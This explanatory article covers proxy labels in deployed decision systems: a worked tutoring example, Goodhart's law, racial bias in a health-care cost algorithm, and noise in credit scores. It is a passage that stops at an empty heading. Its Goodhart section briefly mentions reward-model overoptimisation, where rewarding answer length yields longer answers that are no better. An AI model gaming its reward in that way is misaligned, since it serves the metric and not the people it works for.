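# Proxy objectives in deployed AI systems: when a score differs from what it stands for

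## What a proxy is and how a deployed system comes to depend on one

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they cannot measure, or cannot measure in time. The thing it replaces is the target, which is what the people running a system want to know or bring about. Organisations that automate decisions depend heavily on proxies. A hospital wants to know which patients need care, and a bank wants to know which applicants will manage a loan. Their databases record neither of these targets, so developers train models to predict bills and missed payments, which the databases do contain.

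Many targets are also constructs, properties that people can't observe directly and must infer from measurements. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) give the example of socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. No instrument measures that, so the simplest approach is to treat income as if it were the same thing. They argue that many of the harms researchers find in unfair algorithms come directly from mismatches between a construct and its measurement. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) list similar pairs from decision-support systems: medical need and the cost of care, creditworthiness and loan default, job performance and supervisors' reviews.

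### One decision, step by step

In an invented example, a college has a limited number of tutoring places and wants to give them to first-year students who will not learn the mathematics course without help. The target is that need for help. Nobody can observe it in September, or even afterwards in the students who were tutored, because nobody sees how they would have done alone.

The college therefore needs a label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. It picks failure in the final exam because it has ten years of results on file. This label already differs from the target. A student who understood the course may fail because of a fever on exam day, while another may pass after cramming for three days and forget everything by summer. The label also omits how badly a student failed, since marks of 49 and 5 are both recorded as failures.

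The next component is the inputs, which are the facts the model uses about each current student. The college has attendance and homework marks, but no data on which students work night shifts or have a brother do their homework. Guerdan and colleagues include this gap in their general diagram of such systems. For example, a doctor can use a test result that arrived a minute ago, while the model has only the medical records.

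The model then compresses the inputs. Suppose it has learned this rule for the risk of failing, in percent:

risk = 100 − 0.4 × attendance − 0.4 × homework mark

Mira attended 50% of classes and averages 90 on homework, so her risk is 100 − 20 − 36 = 44. Tom attended 90% and averages 50, so his is also 100 − 36 − 20 = 44. This result is a score, a number that a model gives to a person or an output as the basis for a decision. Other systems compress information differently. Some compute an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, image or record, so that software can compare items by how close their lists are. Others infer a trait, such as conscientiousness, from a video.

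Finally, a threshold turns the score into a decision. The college offers a place to everyone who scores 40 or above, so Mira and Tom both get one. Neither would if the threshold were 45. The college treats a student who scores 41 the same as one who scores 95, and offers nothing to a student who scores 39.

Now suppose that Mira works nights, learns from the textbook and needs no tutor, while Tom attends nearly every class without following it. No threshold can separate them, because the system has given both a score of 44 and decides from that score alone. In symbols, if s(x₁) = s(x₂), then d(s(x₁)) = d(s(x₂)) for every decision rule d. Similarly, a rule that uses only an embedding or an inferred trait must treat two people alike if they have the same one, however much they differ otherwise.

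Some of this loss can be repaired. Mira's and Tom's records differ, so a formula that gave homework more weight would tell them apart. Jonas has the same attendance and homework marks as Tom, but he understands everything and does his homework carelessly. No formula based on those records can distinguish the two, so the college would have to collect something new about them. Loss matters when the missing facts bear on the target, and often they don't. A score that ignores the colour of a student's bag, for example, has dropped nothing that the college wants to know.

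### Measurement error, and what accuracy figures cover

Measurement error is the difference between a measured value and the true one. Jacobs and Wallach model each measurement of a person's height as the true height plus an error. With a ruler, it is often reasonable to treat the errors as random noise around zero, so the average of many measurements approaches the true height. On dating websites, however, both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Averaging doesn't remove this kind of systematic error, which is called bias.

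Accurate income records can still lead to errors if income is measured over the wrong period. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British benefits system that measured income over a rolling month. A claimant who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so could lose benefit.

Developers usually judge a model by how well it predicts its label, and two common measures are calibration and AUC. A model is well calibrated if its predictions match actual outcomes at each level of the score, so that about 44 in 100 students with a score of 44 fail. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two students who failed had scores of 70 and 44, and two who passed had 50 and 20, the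 student who failed would have the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of one failure and one pass, giving an AUC of 0.75. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a model that gave every student the college's average failure rate would be well calibrated but have an AUC of 0.5, making it useless for choosing whom to tutor.

Both figures compare the score with the label, not with the target. A model with an AUC of 1 would rank every student who goes on to fail above every student who passes, including those who fail because of a fever. The college trains the model on exam failure, checks it against exam failure and sets the threshold with exam failure in view, so no routine report shows a gap between exam failure and need. This is largely how a system comes to depend on its proxy. Guerdan and colleagues find the same habit in research on how people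 and models decide together. Researchers commonly grade both against the available labels as "ground truth", which would count a tutor as wrong for correctly judging that the feverish student needed no help. Few of the experiments that the group re-examined studied any cause of a gap between label and target.

The decisions also change the data. Students with high risk scores get tutors, and if the tutoring works, they pass. The next round of training data will then label these high-risk students "pass", and a model trained on those data without a record of who had a tutor will underestimate the risk for such students. Guerdan and colleagues point out that the proxy can even get worse while the target improves, as when a treatment programme raises a patient's medical costs but improves the patient's health.

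Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. If the college moves its lectures online and counts log-ins as attendance, 90% attendance no longer means what it did in the training data. The old calibration and AUC were measured on students in lecture halls, so the college would have to measure both again.

### The other meaning of "proxy"

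Writers on discrimination use "proxy" in a different sense, to mean a feature that reveals a protected attribute such as race or sex. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) defines proxy discrimination as using a seemingly neutral feature in a predictive model as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. The standard example, which *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) also uses, is the American zip code as a proxy for race in lending.

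Tschantz sets aside the first meaning of "proxy", a measured outcome that stands in for the outcome of interest. He imagines an actuary who wants to know which prisoners will reoffend after parole. Her data show only who was convicted again, which is not the same thing, because some reoffenders escape arrest and some convictions are false. Tschantz grants that one could call this "proxying", but he assumes that everyone accepts reconviction as the thing to predict. He asks whether the model recreates race from the other features.

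The college could have both problems at once. Suppose the bus from one district arrives five minutes after the lecturer takes the register, and most students from an ethnic minority live in that district. Attendance is then partly a proxy for ethnicity, while exam failure is still a proxy for need. These problems need different remedies, because dropping attendance from the model would not help the student with the fever, and a better label would not stop attendance from carrying information about ethnicity. It is clearest to use "proxy" alone for the stand-in for a target, and to name the protected attribute when the other meaning applies.

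In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how these problems interact. They measured the strength of proxies for a protected attribute by training a second model to predict the attribute from all the other features and taking its AUC. Deleting the race column achieves little because the other columns often contain enough information to reconstruct it. In the training data of seven datasets, they removed members of the disadvantaged group, changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and made the proxies stronger or weaker. They left the test data unchanged. Removing people did less harm than the field usually assumes. Wrong labels did more harm, and could do far more when proxies were strong. This makes sense because a model must be able to identify a group from its inputs to reproduce errors specific to that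 group. However, the errors in the training data were introduced artificially, and the unaltered test labels come from the same kinds of records on income, credit and recidivism, which may have errors of their own.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy can also get worse because people act on it. The best-known statement of this comes from monetary policy. In 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, helped estimate how the amount of money people want to hold depends on incomes and interest rates. The relation looked stable, so the Bank argued that it could lift direct limits on lending and steer the money supply through interest rates alone. The new policy began in 1971.

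Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that within a couple of years the equation had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, which includes interest-bearing deposits. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart accepts that policy was far too weak, but attributes much of the breakdown to the change of rules. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, and they raised their deposit rates so far that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. The relation for narrow money held up. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern abroad, where the measure that failed most clearly was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its main indicator.

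Goodhart wrote in what he calls a "jocular footnote", at a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia, that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original wording.

The version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997). In *'Improving ratings'*, which is about the audit of British universities, she wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following an earlier discussion by Keith Hoskin and made the law shorter and more general. Her "target" is the figure that people try to reach, so it is the proxy in the vocabulary above. Her sentence omits Goodhart's "tend to", which makes it firmer than his and, taken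 literally, too strong.

Manheim and Garrabrant show why by separating four mechanisms. They imagine a regulator who has a goal G but knows too little to act on it directly. The regulator instead uses a metric M and accepts anything whose M is above some threshold, much as the college does with its scores.

In the regressional variant, M is G plus noise, so selecting for high M also selects for high noise. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a tall team with some poor players in it. Players with a high M are still better on average, but by less than the coach would expect from M alone. Manheim and Garrabrant say that every inexact metric has this effect, while *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest variant to deal with. Both can be true, because a coach can learn to discount extreme scores without being able to remove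 the noise.

The extremal variant is harder to anticipate. Selection reaches a range where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary weather may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, leading an engineer to underestimate the storm damage.

These two variants arise from selection alone. The causal variant arises when an intervention changes the metric without changing the goal in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. If good answers tend to be long only because they are informative, rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better.

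In the adversarial variant, other people with goals of their own respond to the metric. The usual example is a story, possibly a legend, about colonial India, where the British offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. The variants often occur together. How much they matter depends on the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a process selects or trains for a high value of the proxy, and on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that how common they are determines whether optimising the proxy further is merely useless or does harm.

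### Why people use proxies anyway

A proxy is usually unavoidable because constructs can't be measured directly and many targets are still in the future when a decision is made. Machine learning also requires one because training adjusts a model until some computable quantity improves, so developers must choose that quantity before they can start. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, conclude that in deep learning a measure is the target by definition, which makes Goodhart's law more pressing there than elsewhere. They still oppose abandoning metrics, because data can correct hunches.

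Human judgment relies on proxies too. If the college abolished its model and asked lecturers to name the students who need a tutor, the lecturers would go by who looks lost in class and would miss students who nod to hide their confusion. They would have context that the model lacks, but also biases that nobody has written down. A fair objection to a proxy therefore has to be about a specific problem, such as error that is large, falls mainly on one group, or grows once people know about the score. Researchers have tests of validity for such problems. Exam failure may be a perfectly good label for the college if fevers are rare and affect all groups of students equally, but it is a poor one if the bus also makes students from one district late for the exam.

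## Health-care spending used to find the patients who need most help

Many American health systems run care management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. Nurses keep in touch with each patient and help coordinate treatment, and the patient gets extra primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to score all their patients and look for candidates among those with the highest scores. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) quotes an industry estimate that tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

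Outside researchers can rarely study such tools because most are proprietary. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, inputs and label of one widely used commercial product, and could link them to patients' medical records. The product used a year of insurance claims data, including age, diagnoses, medicines and past costs. Its developer had excluded race. The stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, but the label, the outcome the product was trained to predict, was the total cost of each patient's care in the following year.

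### Equal costs and unequal health

The study covered insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who saw some background data and considered whether the programme would help them.

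A comparison of averages gives little hint of a problem. Black patients had slightly higher scores than White patients (the 52nd percentile against the 50th) and higher costs ($8,442 a year against $7,540). But they were also much sicker, with 1.9 active chronic conditions each against 1.2. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If R is the score and Y is an outcome, the score is equally well calibrated for both groups when

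E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

that is, when patients with the same score have the same average outcome. They ran this test once with cost as the outcome and once with health.

The score predicted cost well but was a poor measure of health. Black patients with a median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Because a count of conditions gives mild and severe illness the same weight, the researchers also looked at blood pressure and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. Using earlier medical studies, the researchers calculated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30%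 difference in mortality.

To see how many places the gap affected, the researchers simulated a correction. They swapped a White patient above the 97th percentile of scores with a Black patient below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure measures the size of the gap, and a better model would probably not reach it. The swaps rely on illness counts that nobody had when the software computed the scores, and they never add a sick White patient from below the cutoff.

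### Why an accurate prediction of cost had to be biased on health

Health care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was still $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if many of them got treatment late.

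The data can't show why less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on poverty, which can make it hard to travel to a clinic or take time off work, even with insurance. Other research examines patients' distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

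Whatever causes the spending gap, an accurate prediction of cost will reproduce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each chronic condition adds $3,000 to a patient's yearly costs, that care for a Black patient costs $1,800 less per year than care for a White patient with the same conditions, and that a model predicts every patient's cost exactly. White patients with a predicted cost of $9,000 then have three conditions. Black patients with three conditions have a predicted cost of $7,200, and those with a predicted cost of $9,000 have 3.6 conditions on average. In general, if each condition adds *a* to yearly costs and the spending gap is *g*, Black patients have *g/a* more conditions on average than White patients with the same score.

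Prediction error doesn't appear in that formula, so more data or a better algorithm would not close the gap. Leaving out race did not close it either. In this simple model, the only ways to make the score fair on health are to remove the difference in spending or to change the label.

Researchers call this problem label bias, meaning that the recorded label differs systematically from the target, often by more for one group than another. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, by Coots, Linn and colleagues, reviews seven medical algorithms and describes similar concerns about several of them. For example, an early heart risk score predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which is more common among Black people. Doctors who used the score to judge the risk of heart problems in general could have underestimated that risk for Black patients.

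### Three labels for the same patients

To find out how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, without race, on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the remaining patients. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table shows the share of all costs and illness that fell on the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, and the share of those patients who were Black.

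| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models' predictive performance as similar. That seems fair for avoidable costs, where the worst model found 18.2% and the best 21.5%. The difference is larger for illness, since the third model's top-ranked patients had about 40% more active conditions than the cost model's. The Black share of the top group changed most, nearly doubling from 14.1% to 26.7%. A developer who compared these models only on total cost would have picked the first one.

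The main argument against the cost label is the difference in health between patients with the same score. The share of selected patients who are Black isn't enough to show which label is right, because groups can differ in how much care they need. Coots and colleagues warn against judging algorithms by whether they select each group at the same rate. In their lung cancer example, equal screening rates would mean scanning many Asian and Hispanic people at low risk while missing some Black people at high risk.

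### How much doctors corrected

The software did not make the final decision for most patients, and a doctor who knows a patient can see things that a claims record omits. Obermeyer and colleagues looked at the patients who enrolled, who made up 1.3% of the sample, counting each patient once per year. Of these, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health regardless of score would have raised it to 29.2%.

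So the doctors did little to correct the racial gap, although enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended and whether the patient lived in a nursing home. The selection also seems to have favoured less expensive patients. Enrolled patients had almost the same amount of chronic illness as a random draw at the same scores would have had, but they accounted for 2.9% of all costs instead of 4.4%. Perhaps doctors passed over some very expensive patients because they thought a care manager could do little for them, but the study can't confirm this.

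### The aim of saving money

Obermeyer and colleagues accept part of the argument that cost was the right label because the programme was supposed to save money. They call the developer's choice reasonable, since lower costs were one of the programme's aims and patients with high future costs might offer the largest savings. Predicting cost was also standard practice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

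Total cost is a poor label even for a programme meant only to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management saves money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, while it raises spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost would therefore be closer to the financial aim, and the model trained on it put about 50% more Black patients in the top group than the total-cost model did. Even when the model was trained on chronic conditions, the patients it ranked in the top group accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the total-cost model, so a hospital could have switched from predicting cost to predicting illness and still identified almost as much of the spending it hoped to prevent.

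The objection also has a more basic problem, which is that high predicted costs need not mean large savings. A saving is the difference between what a patient would cost without the programme and with it. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) give the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, whose predicted costs are very high but who can gain little from a care manager for the time being. A patient who has just started on insulin may cost far less and still avoid a hospital stay because someone helped at the right moment.

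### Benefit as the target

The same reasoning applies to illness. A hospital with few places wants to know which patients will do better because of the programme, and a very sick patient may not be one of them. Neither cost nor illness measures this. The target is a causal effect, which researchers usually write as

benefit = Y(0) − Y(1)

where Y(0) is the patient's chance of a bad outcome without the programme and Y(1) is the chance with it. Suppose Ann has a 60% chance of a hospital stay without a care manager and 58% with one, while Ben's chance falls from 25% to 10%. A model that predicts Y(0), the baseline risk, ranks Ann first. Ben would gain more than seven times as much.

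Health systems know that the patients who need the most help may not be the ones who would benefit most from it. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that health systems get around this by assuming the two groups are the same, which turns a difficult causal question into an ordinary prediction problem. Even a perfect measure of illness would therefore be a proxy for benefit, so changing the label from cost to illness fixes only part of the problem.

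The assumption holds better in some programmes than in others. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, tested it with data from five randomised trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but benefits varied a great deal among people with the same risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a result from unemployment insurance, where the predicted length of a person's unemployment was generally unrelated to how much services helped.

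Predicting benefit is much harder than predicting risk, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the programme. Sharma and Wilder simulated accurate predictions by giving their model part of the outcome data in advance. Choosing people by predicted benefit then did substantially better than choosing them by risk, even under a welfare measure that gave extra weight to people at high risk. Without the advance data, most of the trials had data too poor for accurate predictions. A hospital that has never run a trial of its programme may therefore have good reason to keep using illness as a proxy.

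Some people may also defend choosing patients by illness on moral grounds, because they think the sickest have the first claim on help even if others would gain more from it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* treats this as a legitimate reason to prioritise by risk. For someone who holds this view, need is the target itself, and the evidence about benefit matters less. But the view doesn't justify using cost as the label, since that put healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

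Some programmes have tried to predict benefit anyway. DuBard and Jackson (2018), in *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy*, describe one in North Carolina for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. They first estimated what each managed patient would have cost without a care manager, using data from patients who didn't have one. They then trained a second model to predict the difference between this estimate and the patient's actual cost, which they called "impactability". They estimated that care management saved $5,922 per patient over six months among the 5,000 patients with the highest impactability, compared with $1,650 among the 5,000 with the highest scores on a standard risk measure.

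That comparison probably makes the new score look better than it is. DuBard and Jackson did not randomise patients, and they tested the score on the same patients whose savings they had used to build it. They also measured benefit in dollars, so they would count care management as a failure for a patient if it improved her health but raised her costs.

Sheth and colleagues used emergency visits and hospital stays instead of dollars, and tested their method on new patients. They studied 9,266 Medicaid patients in Washington State, all from the 30% with the highest predicted risk. In September 2024, one group of clinics began ranking these patients by predicted benefit, while another kept ranking them by risk. Care managers didn't know which method had produced their lists. The top thirds of the two rankings had only 20.4% overlap. Ranking by benefit favoured patients with newer illnesses,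 unfilled prescriptions and insurance problems.

The clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patients per month than the 187.5 expected. Halving hospital use by reordering a list would be remarkable, and there are reasons for caution. The clinics were not randomly assigned, and all but one of the study's authors work for Waymark, which provides the service and could profit from the algorithm. Care managers also reached only 31% of the patients, among whom the estimated reduction was 208.4 per 1,000. If the programme had no effect on anyone else, the reduction across the whole group would be about 64, not 92. The margins of error are wide enough to explain the difference, or something else may have improved at those clinics. A randomised trial would help to settle this. A health system would also need new evidence for each programme, since a patient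 who gains from a pharmacist's advice may gain nothing from a phone call.

### The vendor, the regulators and later research

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the software's maker after finishing their analysis. The company repeated it on 3,695,943 patients from its own national data and also found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

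The product was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. In October 2019 the heads of New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, asking the company either to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it (*Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, Star Tribune, 2019). The company replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". In a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", saying that hospitals were supposed to combine the cost model with other information, especially the doctor's expertise.

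Optum's first reply is true, and it is a good answer for some customers. An actuary who sets insurance premiums wants to know future costs, so cost is the target for that purpose, not a proxy. But Optum also sells the product for choosing patients. On its undated web page, *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, it promises to identify the people "who will benefit most" from health programmes. The hospital's enrolment figures suggest that the doctor's expertise made little difference to the racial gap.

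Optum has since offered customers a wider choice of labels. Its 2022 white paper on the software behind Impact Pro, *Symmetry Risk Engine*, lists models that predict hospital admissions and avoidable emergency visits as well as cost. The paper mentions a review board that checks models for unintended consequences, including for health equity, but it gives accuracy figures for whole populations without breaking them down by race. A 2024 product sheet, *Analyze future risk and health care usage*, still recommends the software for finding members "who would benefit most", although the models it describes predict costs and events, not the effect of a programme.

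The white paper also contains a worked example that shows how access to care can affect a cost score. A 62-year-old woman with diabetes and other conditions has a score of 5.16, meaning Optum expects her to cost about five times as much as an average patient. The largest contribution comes from 15 "clusters" of contact with health-care providers about her diabetes in the last three months. Each adds 0.0872, for a total of 1.31. If she were just as ill but had only three such clusters, perhaps because she couldn't get time off work, her score would fall by 12 × 0.0872 = 1.05, to 4.11.

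New York's financial services department returned to the subject in July 2024, when it told insurers to test their AI systems for unfair discrimination and look for less biased alternatives. The instructions cover underwriting and pricing, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. The 2019 dispute, by contrast, was about who gets extra care.

Not every cost model shows the same gap. *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias* (Rode and Leida, 2020) reports a similar test of two cost models for Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers older people. Rode and Leida's own firm, a competitor of Optum, sells both models. They compared 135,247 Black patients with the same number of White patients of similar ages. In the top 3% of scores from one model, White patients averaged 21.7 chronic conditions and Black patients averaged 21.5.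 Rode and Leida suggest that their models do better because they don't use past costs as an input and make little use of past procedures. Another explanation is that their data contained little of the spending gap that caused the problem at the hospital. The Black patients in their sample had about as many recorded conditions as the White patients and cost slightly more.

Their measure of health also came from insurance claims, so, as they acknowledge, it missed any illness that no doctor had recorded. If Black patients see doctors less often, their illnesses may be missing from both the score and the data used to check it, and the check will then find no gap. Coots and colleagues describe a way around this for diabetes. A label based only on doctors' diagnoses would miss people with poor access to care, so they added blood test results from a national health survey, which can detect diabetes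 in people who have never been diagnosed.

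## Credit scores for borrowers with short credit histories

A credit score is meant to show how likely a person is to repay a loan. In the United States, credit bureaus keep files on people's loans, credit cards and missed payments, and scoring firms such as FICO and VantageScore turn these files into scores. Banks and some landlords, insurers and employers use the scores as a proxy for creditworthiness. Scoring models are usually trained to predict default, meaning a payment at least 90 days late.

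Someone who has had one credit card for a year has a thin credit file, and a score computed from it can be far too high or far too low. Unlike the errors in the hospital software's cost label, which went in one direction for Black patients, these errors may cancel out on average, but they can still lead a lender to refuse good borrowers.

### How noise reduces the value of a good score

Let θ be an applicant's true risk, on a scale where higher numbers mean safer borrowers. Across all applicants, θ has mean m and variance V. The lender sees only the score

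s = θ + u

where u is random noise with mean zero and variance N, unrelated to θ. Suppose that θ and u both follow normal distributions (bell curves). The lender knows what the average applicant is like, so it can start from m and move part of the way towards the score:

estimate = m + k(s − m)

The error in this estimate is (1 − k)(θ − m) − ku, and the average of its square is

(1 − k)²V + k²N

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives −2(1 − k)V + 2kN = 0, and therefore

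k = V / (V + N)

With normal distributions, this use of the score gives the smallest possible average squared error. If there is no noise, k is 1 and the lender uses the score unadjusted. As the noise grows, k falls towards 0 and every applicant's estimate moves towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage.

Two invented groups have the same distribution of true risk, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 2.2 in group B, so k is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 for A and 1/(1 + 4.84) = 0.17 for B. The lender approves everyone whose estimate is at least 0.5.

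| | Group A (noise 1) | Group B (noise 2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the score, k | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Estimate for an applicant who scores 2 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Score needed for approval | 1.00 | 2.92 |
| Share of applicants approved | 24% | 11% |

In both groups, 31% of applicants have a true value above 0.5. The lender approves less than half as many people from group B, although the groups are equally creditworthy and the errors average zero in each.

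Noise also makes bad scores count for less. If the lender approved everyone with an estimate above −0.5, it would accept 76% of group A and 89% of group B. Noise therefore lowers a group's approval rate when the cutoff is above the group's average and raises it when the cutoff is below.

A lender might instead ignore the difference in noise and treat all applicants with the same score alike. Group B applicants would then default more often than group A applicants at a score of 2 and less often at a score of −2. The equal-score test that revealed the problem with the hospital software would show a gap here too, even though the score has no systematic bias.

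### Defaults that nobody can observe

To measure the noise in real credit scores, researchers have to compare the scores with whether borrowers later defaulted. An applicant whom the bank refuses can't default on the loan, so this outcome is known only for approved applicants, which is called the selective labels problem. Using only approved applicants can mislead, because banks don't approve people at random. Someone who gets a mortgage despite a poor score probably had something else in their favour, such as a large deposit. Approved borrowers with poor scores may therefore repay more often than refused applicants with the same scores would have, which makes the score look less informative than it is.

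In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied a credit score called VantageScore 3.0, using credit files for 50 million people from 2009 to 2017 linked to property and lender records. They inferred ethnic or racial minority status from names and addresses, and counted the bottom quarter of applicants by estimated income as low-income. Both classifications are themselves proxies, and random mistakes in them would tend to make differences between groups look smaller.

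Blattner and Nelson's first method was to check whether each mortgage applicant fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan or credit card. The method assumes that people who default on these debts would also have defaulted on a mortgage. The two kinds of default were closely related among approved applicants, but the researchers could not check this among refused applicants, who may find it easier to keep up with a car loan because they have no mortgage to pay. The method also cannot be used for people with no other debts, whose credit files often contain the least information.

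The second method used bank examinations. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, regulators regularly examine whether banks serve poorer areas, and banks lend more in those areas shortly before an examination. The extra borrowers are people whom the bank would otherwise have narrowly refused. Dividing the extra defaults by the extra loans gives the default rate at the margin of approval, which was estimated at 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others.

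The difference in risk between these marginal borrowers and a bank's average borrowers shows how much the bank knows. A bank with no useful information would in effect pick borrowers at random, so its marginal borrowers would be no riskier than its average ones. The more informative its data, the larger the difference. Blattner and Nelson used this difference, approval rates, and the relation between scores and defaults to estimate how much of the bank's information came from the credit score and how much from other sources.

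This method assumes that an approaching examination makes the bank more lenient without changing who applies, and that nobody loses a loan because of the examination. The first part is plausible because examinations follow a fixed cycle. The method also assumes that normal distributions describe applicants far below the margin, whom banks refuse even before an examination. That is a bigger assumption, because it can't be checked against any data on mortgage defaults.

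The two methods gave similar answers. With other debts as the measure of default, the score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for non-minority applicants, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants. The model based on bank examinations implied gaps of 5% and 10%. In that model, the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others, the same ratio as in the invented example above. Since the methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is fairly good evidence that the extra noise is real.

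### Why a better formula hardly helped

Blattner and Nelson distinguish two possible sources of the noise. "Modelling bias" is a fault in how a model uses the data. American law forbids credit models to use race, so the same formula has to score everyone, and it may fit the majority best because most of the training data come from the majority. "Data bias" means that credit files contain less information about some people. Neither term implies that scores are too low on average.

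Researchers tested for modelling bias by building their own models, from a simple regression to modern machine learning. They used the files of 364,979 mortgage applicants and up to 219 variables. They then trained a separate model for each group, so that one formula didn't have to fit everyone. In another test, they gave the groups equal weight in training. Neither change did much to narrow the accuracy gap.

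A separate model for each group helps when the same fact means different things in different groups. If a high card balance were a warning sign for one group and harmless for another, a shared formula would get at least one of them wrong. Blattner and Nelson found that the separate models relied on much the same variables, with similar effects. The simple regression was worse than the complex models at guessing group membership from the other data, but it gained no more from the split. This is evidence against another explanation, that splitting the complex models added nothing because they had already worked out each person's group.

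The credit files themselves were a more important source of noise. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and the share of people with only one or two accounts was about twice as high among minority consumers. The AUC was also lower for applicants with a serious default on file (0.72) than for those who had never defaulted (0.82), and the share with a serious default was about twice as high among minority applicants.

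The researchers sorted applicants into nine categories by the thickness of their file, their default history and whether they had held a mortgage. Differences in the mix of files accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants. No formula can close this part of the gap, just as no formula could distinguish the college's students Tom and Jonas when their records were the same.

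The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no default on file, so the problem was predicting a first default. Blattner and Nelson added records from payday lenders, which often don't report to the main bureaus, to their models, but the gap did not shrink. Another possible explanation is that low-income and minority workers have less stable earnings, which makes a first default harder for anyone to predict. The evidence for this is only suggestive, but if the explanation is right, some of the gap would remain even if everyone had a thick file.

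### How many more applicants would get a mortgage

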